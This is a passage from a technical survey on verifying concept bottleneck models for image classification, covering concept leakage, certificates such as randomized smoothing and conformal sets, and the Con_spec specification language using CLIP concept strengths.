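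A property has to hold whichever rule the selector picks, so the checker treats the choice as unknown. Take a book with two rules, "c₁" and "c₁ and not c₂", and let s₁ and s₂ stand for their selection. The whole head becomes the formula

(exactly one of s₁ and s₂) ∧ (y ↔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂)).

Both rules require c₁, so y implies c₁. But we can't conclude that c₁ and c₂ together imply y, because the selector may pick the second rule. The method therefore suits necessary conditions, such as "no stop sign without red", better than the sufficient condition a braking car needs. Proving that sufficient condition would require every rule in the rulebook to accept every red octagon.

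Debot and colleagues used a simple checker that tries all concept assignments to prove that a model for adding two handwritten digits never relies on two different digits for the same image. For photographs of faces, they proved that the model never assigns the label "wavy hair" when the concept "bald" is true. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the approach to concepts that the model itself predicts with rules, so a checker can also test whether "black wings" excludes "white wings".

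The selector in these models also receives the image, so they are not strict bottlenecks. Debot and colleagues prove that, with suitable rules in the rule book, the selector can produce any label regardless of the concepts. That freedom explains much of the model's accuracy. When they removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, the model still got 95% of the sums right, while the best strict bottleneck in their comparison got 78%. A proof about the rule book remains valid in such a case, but it establishes little if one of the rules is "always yes".

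### What remains for g

A proof about h starts from the numbers that g produces. To show that the repaired stop-sign rule holds on the road, one would also have to prove that g assigns values of at least 0.9 for both concepts to every image of a red octagonal sign. This is another perceptual specification, with two undefined terms, "red" and "octagonal". "Red" may be easier to write as a formula over pixels than "stop sign" is, although street lighting and shadows change the colour a camera records. "Octagonal" is harder, since a sign seen at an angle does not form a regular octagon in the picture.

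The split is still useful because the same g serves every rule that mentions red, and engineers can measure its errors one concept at a time. Suppose that on test photographs of stop signs, g's score for red falls below 0.9 in 3% of cases and its score for octagon does so in 4%. Then the proved rule covers at least 93% of these photographs. However, the 93% comes from measurements on a sample, and only the part about h is proved.

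### Bottlenecks without hand-made concept labels

Koh and colleagues needed people to label the concepts, which is expensive and limits the vocabulary. Later designs take the labels from vision-language models, and often use a language model to list visual features that would help to recognise each class. Machine-made labels can differ noticeably from experts' labels.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) starts from a trained network and measures how far an image's embedding extends along each concept direction. The directions come from labelled examples or from CLIP's text encoder. The resulting measurements are the input to h. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a variant that also passes the original embedding to h to preserve accuracy. This undoes the split for a verifier, because the embedding becomes a second input to h and a rule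 that mentions only concepts has to hold for every value the embedding might take.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses CLIP only during training. It computes a CLIP score for how well each training image matches each concept phrase, then trains a new layer on top of an ordinary network so that each unit's activation varies across the images in the same pattern as the scores for its phrase.

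*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes two further designs. "Language in a Bottle" (LaBo) feeds CLIP's image-text similarities directly into a linear h, so CLIP must run on every new image and becomes part of g. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a given phrase. The boxes help filter out poor detections, and the remaining yes-or-no labels train g. The training set can also include cut-outs of the boxes to make the concepts less dependent on the background.

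How a bottleneck's concept units are built affects which rules a specification can contain. Units trained on yes-or-no labels have a natural threshold at 0.5, but 0.5 has no such meaning for a CLIP similarity, so whoever writes the rule has to find a threshold for each phrase. Debole and colleagues also describe a design that discovers directions in the embedding space and then names them. Its users cannot fix the vocabulary in advance, so an engineer who wants a rule about octagons may find that no unit has that name.

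Two designs from 2026 change where the concepts come from and where the model uses them. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) writes each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept directions plus a remainder, and uses the weights as concept scores. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed weights of h with a second bottleneck for text. The model turns a class description into a list of concepts and compares it with the image's list, so users can add a class by typing a description. A rule proved for one description would need a new proof if the description were reworded, because the wording determines the weights.

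*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) spreads the concepts over several layers. It puts attributes that many classes share, such as "vertebrate", in early layers and more specific ones, such as "feline", in later layers. To choose the layers, it clusters the embeddings at each depth and counts how many classes fall into the same cluster. A rule that combines general and specific concepts would then refer to several hidden layers, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such rules.

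### Certificates for g and for whole models

Results that extend to the image are much weaker than the proofs about h. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) gives a formula for how far the concept values must move before a linear h changes its answer. In the stop-sign example, this distance is the score divided by 3, the length of the weight vector (2, 2, 1). An image with all three concepts at 1 scores 1.5, so its distance is 0.5, and the nearest point on the boundary is about (0.67, 0.67, 0.83).

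If changing the image by a distance d never moves the concepts by more than L · d, an image change smaller than 0.5/L cannot remove the label. This guarantee is usable only after someone proves a value of L for the particular g, and Sridhar takes L as given. A larger change in the concepts does not always require a larger change in the image, although Sridhar states a theorem that it does. If g turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 10x₂), moving the first concept by 1 takes an image change of 1, but moving the second by 2 takes only 0.2.

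Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, certify whole bottleneck models with randomized smoothing. This method runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, the smoothed answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

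where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.13. The probabilities are estimates from 1,000 samples, so the certificates hold with 95% confidence.

Zhang and colleagues added the noise to the input vector of a generator, a network that turns a vector into an image, rather than to pixels. In a second test, they randomly flipped concepts inside the generator, such as a bird's wing colour, and certified how many flips could be made without changing the label. On generated birds, an ordinary classifier generally had larger certified radii than the bottleneck model under vector noise, and the bottleneck model had no consistent advantage under concept flips. On an easier dataset with ten classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. The certificates cover only images the generator can produce. They also concern the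 stability of the final label, so a model that consistently mistakes brown wings for black could still be certified.

Conformal prediction compares predicted concepts with the true ones. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models in which given logical knowledge links the concepts to the label. The method uses labelled examples to measure how much probability the model tends to give the true answer, and sets a cut-off accordingly. For a new image, it returns every answer whose probability is above the cut-off. This set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

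They compute such sets for concepts and labels and use the logic to remove contradictions. Suppose the task is to add two digits. The model allows 3 or 8 for the first digit and only 5 for the second, and the label set contains 8 and 11. The digits can only add up to 8 or 13, so the sum must be 8 and the first digit must be 3. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) computes label sets from the distance between an image's concept list and a typical list for each class, but its guarantee covers only the label.

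The 90% is an average over images from the same source as the labelled examples, and is not guaranteed to hold for one particular image or against an attacker. Large vocabularies also weaken the result. In the basic construction of Bortolotti and colleagues, a 90% guarantee for 112 concepts together requires about 99.9% for each, and the set may then contain both answers for many yes-or-no concepts. They offer an alternative that avoids dividing the allowed error among the concepts.

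There appears to be no published proof about g that holds for every image in a box of pixel values. Dankworth and Schwalbe have since run their planned experiments, but their attacks cannot prove that a rule holds. The query would be easy to write: the inputs lie in the box, and the output for "red" is below 0.9. But the g that Koh and colleagues used for birds is far larger than the networks Xie and colleagues verified.

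## Does a bottleneck unit mean what its label says?

A rule about a unit called "octagon" is useful only if the unit's value depends on whether the picture shows an octagon. Training on concept labels encourages this, and Koh and colleagues got concept errors of only about 3% on birds. But high concept accuracy doesn't rule out that a unit also carries information about something else, which researchers call leakage, or that its value depends on the wrong part of the picture.

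### A label hidden in the decimals

Suppose a model has to tell stop signs from octagonal wall clocks, and its only concept is "octagon". Every picture shows an octagon, so the true concept doesn't help predict the label. Suppose also that g outputs 0.96 for stop signs and 0.94 for clocks. Both values round to "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. A head that predicts "stop sign" whenever g's output exceeds 0.95 also gets every label right.

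*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the label that soft concepts add to hard ones:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the hard concepts and ĉ the soft values. H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits, given the values after the bar. If half the pictures show stop signs, the hard concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft value removes it, so the leakage is one bit.

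For this head, a verifier can prove the rule "octagon at least 0.96 implies stop sign". The rule is false with the more natural threshold of 0.5, because 0.94 is a counterexample. The proof holds even if g is defective, because it concerns only the numbers that h receives. But in this model 0.96 works as a code for "stop sign", so anyone who reads the rule as a statement about octagons is misled. If a person sees that a clock is a perfect octagon and corrects its octagon value to 1, the head classifies the clock as a stop sign.

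If h received rounded values, its input would be 1 for every picture, so it would give them all the same label. The model would be right half the time, and its developers would notice that they need another concept.

### The early findings

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee x-ray models with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. When they trained the concept predictor and the prediction head jointly, the typical error in the severity grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. The joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so removing nine of them raised the error by at most 0.08. A head that received the true value of the same single concept had much larger errors, between 0.59 and 0.80. When the two parts were trained separately, the errors were much closer to those of the head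 that received the true value.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that training g first does not prevent leakage. They removed all 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained two units, "is 4" and "is 5", on the rest, so both concepts were false for every image. A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two soft values, with 69% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier's output depends on how far an image lies from its decision boundary, so "is 4" may be slightly higher for a 9 than for a 0.

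They also tested units for purity. A unit is pure if its value predicts its own concept but not other, independent concepts. In one test the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had units for only two. Each unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Even with a unit for every concept, each unit predicted the others' concepts with AUCs above 0.6.

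Information can also leak through the relation between units. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a model that tells cats from dogs using "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. If g scores fur slightly higher than tail for cats and does the reverse for dogs, h can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. A person who sets "fur" to 1 destroys this signal, which may be why correcting concepts made the grades less accurate in one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models.

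### A penalty on extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

One proposed remedy penalizes the information a unit carries about the image beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty amounts to the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls the octagon unit towards the same value for every picture of an octagon, and random noise added to the units during training blurs the small differences that remain.

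To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images, such as an object's position, from the concept labels. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about these properties the units removed beyond what the true concepts removed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained with the strongest penalty they tried. The first two datasets contain images of simple objects, and the others contain photographs.

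| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple objects, the penalty removed the measured leakage but also most of the label accuracy, because the concepts did not contain enough information for the task. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little leakage. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on any dataset, so it would not have distinguished the leaky models from the clean ones.

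The measurement can also miss leakage. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was 2.5%, but label accuracy was still 100%. Since the concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy, the units must have carried most of the information about the label.

The penalty should make a specification's thresholds easier to choose, because it moves the values for "present" and "absent" apart. But it only encourages this separation during training, so a verifier cannot assume that g outputs a value near 3 for every octagon.

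### Hard concepts and the case for leakage

Rounding the concepts is the most direct response to leakage, especially if h is trained on the true concepts rather than on g's outputs, with their decimals and mistakes. A proved rule such as "red and octagon implies stop sign" then cannot depend on information encoded in the decimals, though it can still mislead if g gets the concepts wrong. Mahinpei and colleagues also warn that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a good deal of information about an image.

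A hard model in which each concept prediction takes the earlier ones into account loses accuracy. In experiments by Almudévar and colleagues, it scored 75.5% on birds, about two points below the ordinary bottleneck, and 24.2% on MPI3D.

A hard model's prediction also depends on how it combines the concept probabilities. Havasi and colleagues' model averages the head's predictions over the possible concept combinations, weighted by their probabilities, rather than rounding each concept at 0.5. Suppose the head h predicts "stop sign" exactly when red and octagon are both 1, and g gives each a probability of 0.6. If the two are independent, the chance that both are present is 0.36, so the model predicts "no stop sign" although each concept is more likely than not. The rule still holds for h, but it doesn't follow that the model predicts "stop sign" whenever red and octagon are each probably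 present.

Havasi and colleagues add a side-channel of unnamed yes-or-no units to recover accuracy. These units learn whatever else is needed to predict the label, and users can average them out when they need an answer that depends only on the named concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. In a bird classification task with only 22 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good (average AUC 93.7% against 93.9%). Because its training also penalised label errors made when the true concept values were filled in, correcting concepts by hand still improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of the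 five largest weights for each species in its head belonged to the same concepts as in the independent model.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concept list lacks and leaves each concept in a known place where a person can change it. That standard is reasonable for a radiologist who wants to correct a model, but it doesn't help a verifier much. A proof has to cover the worst combination of all 500 unnamed values, which together can outweigh the named concepts even if each has a small weight. The strict model is easier to verify, but it misclassifies more than half the birds. A developer with an incomplete concept list has to choose between the two models or pay for more concept labels.

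### Bottlenecks that work with meaningless names

In many post-hoc bottlenecks, which add concept units to a finished encoder, the names of the units hardly affect the answers. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave such models random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts. The models were still more than 85% accurate on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

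This can happen because g's last step and h are both linear. The fire engine has embedding (3, 4) and the tomato has embedding (4, −3). Two units labelled "furry" and "Roman" could compute u = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₁ − z₂, respectively. A head that scores "truck" as 1.5u − 0.5v and "tomato" as 0.5u + 1.5v then gives the fire engine 11 and 2, and the tomato −2 and 11. The original head gave the same scores without a bottleneck. A verifier can also prove that "furry at least 5 and Roman at most 0" implies "truck", since the truck score then exceeds the tomato score by u − 2v, which is at least 5. The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on whether the "furry" unit detects fur.

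Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU layer inside g so that the two linear steps no longer merge into one. This removes the algebraic shortcut, but it doesn't limit what each unit encodes. In Mahinpei and colleagues' work, the digit units leaked even though the network had such layers.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that if embeddings vary in only m independent directions, a head can almost always reconstruct them from m random units, even when each embedding has more than m numbers. In their tests on CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with real concept vocabularies did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

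They then ran a test close to what a specification writer needs. They replaced the trained head with the rule that follows from the true meanings of the concepts, and left the units unchanged. The test used computer-generated images of objects that differed in shape, colour and texture, with 36 classes.

| How the units learned their concepts | Accuracy with trained head | Accuracy with written rule |
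|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 100% | 98% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. Random label errors did little harm because they largely cancel out in training. Systematic errors, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water, teach the unit the wrong concept. The Grounding DINO result is probably an extreme case, because that detector learned from natural photographs and rarely recognised the artificial shapes. The units trained on its labels still had an average concept accuracy of 85%. A unit can reach that accuracy by nearly always outputting "no" if its concept is usually absent.

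A trained head can compensate for units that don't represent the concepts they are named after, so it may violate rules written from those names even when the model classifies well. If a developer used the written rule as the head instead, every property that follows from the rule would hold by construction, but with the Grounding DINO units the model would still be wrong 96% of the time.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

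Debole and colleagues compared machine-made concept labels with expert ones on three datasets, using the same concept list for both. The quality of the machine labels varied widely. On birds, Grounding DINO had 97% precision (the share of the concepts it reported that were correct) and 90% recall (the share of the concepts present that it found). On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the best labels came from a small version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On the artificial scenes of Shapes3D, CLIP had the highest precision, at only 32%, and its recall was 30%.

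Models trained on these labels often predicted the final label well despite predicting the concepts poorly. On birds, a label-free bottleneck had an F1 score of 0.68 for the species, compared with 0.69 for a bottleneck with expert labels, but its average concept AUC was 0.25, compared with 0.91. Guessing should give an AUC of about 0.5, so it is safer to use such low values to rank the models than to treat them as exact measurements. The model trained on Grounding DINO's bird labels had a concept AUC of 0.79, so good machine labels did help. Larger vision-language models might annotate better than the ones in this 2025 comparison, but they cost more to run.

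Debole and colleagues also measured leakage by checking whether the predicted concepts contained more information about the label than the true ones did, starting with the concepts least related to the label. Scores range from 0 (no leakage) to 1. On the faces, where the label was the person's gender, the expert-labelled bottleneck scored 0.41 and the one trained with Grounding DINO scored 0.92. On the birds, the expert-labelled bottleneck leaked most, at 0.10, while the label-free one scored 0.01 despite its poor concepts.

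Leakage and wrong concepts are therefore separate defects. With hard concepts and a head trained on their true values, extra information encoded in the decimals of concept values can't undermine a proof. But the "octagon" unit may still have learned the wrong concept from bad labels. The specification then constrains whatever that unit detects, and only a comparison with human labels can show what that is.

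### Looking at the right part of the picture

A unit can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit bottleneck models, but there is reason to expect this result because every bird of a species has the same attribute labels in the training data. A photograph with the legs out of sight is still labelled with a leg colour, and g can learn to predict that label from the rest of the bird.

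Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, tested for dependence on the background by masking it. On bird photographs, an ordinary bottleneck's concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3%, and its label accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. With 112 concepts, the drop in concept accuracy means about six more wrong concepts per photograph, which may explain much of the drop in label accuracy.

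They also examined the filters inside g, which each respond to a certain visual pattern. Their "integrity" score is high if filters that respond alike serve the same concept and the filters for one concept are not scattered over several such groups. On birds, the ordinary bottleneck scored 0.50. A variant with richer concept representations predicted concepts slightly better but scored only 0.36. Training that encouraged well-separated groups raised the score to 0.62 with nearly the same concept accuracy. Under masking, the label accuracy of the model trained this way fell by 41%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Each result comes from a single training run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't show that the filters respond to the right part of the image.

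Spatially grounded bottlenecks are meant to show where in an image each concept appears. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first train an image generator and an encoder that turns each image into the generator's input vector. The concept units read this vector. To locate a concept, the method shifts the vector in the concept's direction by different amounts, generates a new image each time and marks the regions that change consistently. A doctor can then check whether a unit for a lung abnormality responds to the lung.

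Developers have to train a new generator and encoder for every kind of image. The concept predictions were about as good as those of existing models, with average F1 scores of 63% on skin lesions and 39% on chest x-rays. In the example images that Fang and colleagues show, the marked regions look more precise than those of other methods, but they give no score for how well the marked regions match the true ones. The regions come from the generator's reconstruction of the image, so they can miss a detail that the encoder lost. "Verifiable" in the title means that a person can check the marked regions by eye, and the method does not prove anything about a set of inputs.

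If a unit relies on the wrong evidence, a proof about h still holds, but the measurements that connect the proof to real roads become less reliable. In the earlier example, the proved rule covered at least 93% of test photographs of stop signs. If the "octagon" unit responds partly to the pole below the sign, that figure is correct for those photographs but too high for signs mounted on walls.

### Changing the concepts and keeping the label

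An attacker can try to change the concept outputs without changing the predicted class, so that the model gives the right answer with a false explanation. Huang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sinha and colleagues on adversarial changes to the inputs of concept-based models. Huang and colleagues also show that this can happen without an attacker. When they masked the relevant parts of a hummingbird, two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, but the model still named the right species.

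A proved rule limits such attacks. For example, with hard (0 or 1) concepts, the stop-sign head with the score 2 · red + 2 · octagon + text − 3.5 outputs "stop sign" exactly when red and octagon are both present. An attacker who wants to keep that label can therefore change only "text", however they alter the pixels.

Soft concepts give the attacker more options, because this head still outputs "stop sign" when red is 0.3 and octagon and text are both 1. The rule that red and octagon values of at least 0.9 imply "stop sign" remains true, but it doesn't cover such an image. The car would still brake, but a monitor that relies on the concept values would wrongly report that the sign is not red.

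The smoothing certificates of Zhang and colleagues concern only the final label, so they remain valid under such an attack but cannot detect it.

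## How can a vision-language model give meaning to concept predicates?

A developer may want to check an already trained classifier against rules about concepts without rebuilding it as a bottleneck or paying for concept labels. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduces a specification language, Con_spec, for this purpose. Its rules contain only the names of concepts and classes. A vision-language model such as CLIP supplies the numbers used to determine whether a rule holds for a given image.

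### The grammar

Con_spec has two kinds of basic statement. The strength predicate >(x, con₁, con₂) means that concept con₁ is more strongly present in image x than concept con₂. The statement predict(x, c) means that the classifier assigns class c to x. Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and" and "or":

E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

Someone has to draw up the lists of concepts and classes for each task. "If A then B" is shorthand for "not A or B". When it is clear which image is meant, the statements shorten to con₁ > con₂ and predict(c). A typical specification is:

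predict(truck) → wheels > ears

In words, if the model predicts "truck", wheels must be more strongly present in the image than ears. Mangal and colleagues describe such rules as formal explanations, because they are meant to show that the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons. This description is generous, because a model that ignored wheels would also satisfy the rule as long as the images it labels as trucks score higher for wheels than for ears.

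To state that an image contains a concept, Mangal and colleagues define a further predicate:

hasCon(x, con) = con > conᵢ for every other concept conᵢ on the list

They use it in a rule for a classifier that distinguishes cats, dogs, birds, cars and trucks, with metallic, ears and wheels as the concepts:

hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) → predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

The model must classify an image as a truck or a car if the image contains the concepts metallic and wheels but not ears. Under the literal definition, this rule is vacuous because the first condition requires metallic > wheels and the second requires wheels > metallic, and no image can meet both.

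Mangal and colleagues avoid the conflict by usually comparing a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image. Metallic and wheels then each have to be stronger only than ears. The condition about ears needs its own list of concepts for comparison, because with an empty list hasCon(ears) would be true of every image. If that list contains metallic and wheels, the condition is redundant, since metallic > ears already means that ears is not the strongest. The rule then reduces to "if metallic and wheels are both stronger than ears, predict truck or car".

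### When does a classifier satisfy a specification?

Whether a formula is true depends on the classifier f, the image v and a concept representation map, rep. This map gives each concept a function that turns an image into a number, the strength of the concept in that image. The basic statements then have these meanings:

- con₁ > con₂ is true if rep(con₁)(v) > rep(con₂)(v).
- predict(c) is true if c is the only class with the highest score, so in a tie the classifier predicts no class.

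Satisfaction also requires an input scope B:

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if the formula e is true for every image x in B.

The scope can be every possible array of pixels, a region of those arrays, or a set of test images. With a set of test images, a computer can evaluate the formula on each one without a solver. If the scope B is a small box around a photograph of a truck and the formula is predict(truck), satisfying the formula is the local robustness property with "truck" as the correct label.

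The same classifier can satisfy a rule under one rep and violate it under another. Mangal and colleagues do not restrict how rep computes its numbers, and note that each concept's function could be a neural network. If these functions were trained detectors, a Con_spec rule would resemble the specifications of Xie and colleagues.

### Why compare two concepts?

CLIP users already classify images without further training, a method known as zero-shot classification. They write a caption for each class, such as "An image of a truck", and choose the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the image. That similarity doesn't have to reach a set threshold. Strength predicates apply the same procedure to concepts.

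An absolute threshold would be hard to choose. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) picked concepts strongly linked to one class, such as a part of a certain animal. They averaged CLIP's score for the concept over images of that class with the concept visible, images of the same class without it, and images of another class that never has it. The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

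| Dataset | Linked class, concept visible | Linked class, concept not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (architecture) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

A threshold of 17 would lie between the average scores for the two architecture classes, but it is well above the average for plainly visible bird parts. Scores within each group also typically varied by about two points, more than the gap between the two architecture classes.

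Comparing two concepts' scores removes the need for a threshold, but it assumes the scores are on the same scale. Suppose "text" averages 0.18 over all images and "tail" averages 0.22. A truck with large lettering might score 0.21 for text and 0.22 for tail. The predicate text > tail is then false, even though the text score is above average and the tail score is only average.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, dealt with this by giving each concept its own threshold. When they searched for images that show a concept, they required a similarity at least three standard deviations above that concept's mean. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* instead subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each concept embedding before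 computing the cosine, because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. The resulting strengths can be positive or negative, but zero means the concept is as strong as in the average reference image. If all the reference images showed trucks, a truck could therefore get a negative strength for wheels.

### What comparisons leave out

Whether an image satisfies a Con_spec formula depends only on the predicted class and the ranking of the concepts from strongest to weakest. For example, wheels > ears holds for an image with strengths of 0.24 for wheels and 0.20 for ears, and also for one with strengths of 0.17 and 0.16.

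This makes it impossible to state simply that a concept is absent from an image. The formula ¬(wheels > ears) means only that wheels is no stronger than ears, which can also be true of a picture with wheels in it, such as one of a bicycle beside a large rabbit whose ears dominate. The language also has no way to count wheels or to specify that a pedestrian is to the left of a car. It can't relate two images, because each formula is evaluated on one image at a time.

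A specification writer can get around some of these limits by adding longer phrases to the list of concepts, such as "a pedestrian to the left of a car". Mangal and colleagues suggest something similar, treating "wheels and metallic" as a single concept. The rule then relies on CLIP's text encoder to represent the phrase correctly, but Moayeri and colleagues observed that the encoder often ignores negations.

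The definition of rep also permits an absolute threshold. One could add a dummy concept whose strength is 0.2 in every image and write "wheels > dummy", which the grammar allows. But someone would have to choose the threshold, and the CLIP scores above give little guidance.

### Concept strengths from CLIP alone

Mangal and colleagues compute concept strengths in two ways. The first uses only CLIP. They insert the name of a concept into 69 caption templates, such as "a photo of a {}", "a blurry photo of the {}" and "a photo containing a {} object". The average of the captions' text embeddings is the concept's direction, c. If g is CLIP's image encoder, the strength of the concept in image x is

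rep(con)(x) = cos(g(x), c).

Averaging makes the result depend less on the wording of any one caption. However, most of the templates suit nouns better than adjectives. Only six add the word "object", so most captions for "metallic" are phrases like "a photo of my metallic".

Adding a concept takes only a few more runs of the text encoder. But the method measures what CLIP's embedding contains, so if the classifier under test is a separate network, its own embedding does not affect the concept strengths.

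### An affine map between two models

The second version reads concepts from the tested model's embedding. This embedding lies in a different space, so its numbers have no direct relation to CLIP's concept directions. Moayeri and colleagues found that a single linear layer can translate between the spaces surprisingly well. If f_enc is the tested model's encoder, the translation is the affine map

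z = M · f_enc(x) + d,

where M is a matrix and d a vector. To find them, one passes the same training images through both encoders and minimises the average of

|M · f_enc(x) + d − g(x)|².

This is ordinary least squares, with one regression for each number in CLIP's embedding. The new concept strength is cos(M · f_enc(x) + d, c).

In the earlier two-number example, (1, 0) is CLIP's direction for "red" and (0, 1) is its direction for "has wheels". Suppose the tested model embeds a fire engine as (w₁, w₂) = (2, 1), and the fitted map is z₁ = w₁ + w₂ and z₂ = 2w₁ − w₂ + 1. The mapped embedding is (3, 4), so "has wheels" is stronger than "red". In terms of the tested model's embedding, the predicate z₂ > z₁ becomes w₁ + 1 > 2w₂. A strength predicate is therefore a single linear inequality over that embedding, which is convenient for a solver.

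Moayeri and colleagues used only affine maps so that the translation would change an embedding's content as little as possible. A large neural network in place of M might itself detect whether an image shows wheels, and its output would then reveal less about the tested model.

The method was tested on encoders that had learned from ImageNet without any text. After the translation, some encoders trained without even class labels sorted ImageNet images into 17 broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. Most of the encoders recognised colours better than CLIP, but they were barely better than chance at recognising digits. How well a concept can be recognised after the translation therefore depends on what the tested model had already learned.

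### Validation on RIVAL10

A proof about wheels > ears is of little use unless rep roughly matches people's judgments about wheels and ears. Mangal and colleagues checked this on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including truck, plane, ship and frog. Every photograph has yes-or-no labels for 18 attributes, as *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) explains, and Mangal and colleagues used these attributes as the concepts.

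In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had the attribute. They then paired each relevant concept with each irrelevant one and expected the relevant one to be stronger. Trucks had six relevant concepts (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and 12 irrelevant ones, which gave 6 × 12 = 72 predicates. Frogs had only one relevant concept, "wet", and therefore 17 predicates. The total for the ten classes was 522.

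This step does not need attribute labels if an expert writes the predicates directly. The 70% rule makes some expectations rather loose, because up to three in ten trucks may lack a relevant attribute, and an "irrelevant" one may still be common. For example, tail counts as irrelevant for dogs, so the list includes hairy > tail even for photographs that plainly show a dog's tail.

The tested classifier was a ResNet18, a fairly small image network, with 96.73% accuracy on the test images. CLIP reached 98.79% by zero-shot classification. Both models produce embeddings of 512 numbers. The affine map had an R² of 0.786 on the test images, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. It is unclear from this average whether the remaining 21% matters for telling wheels from ears.

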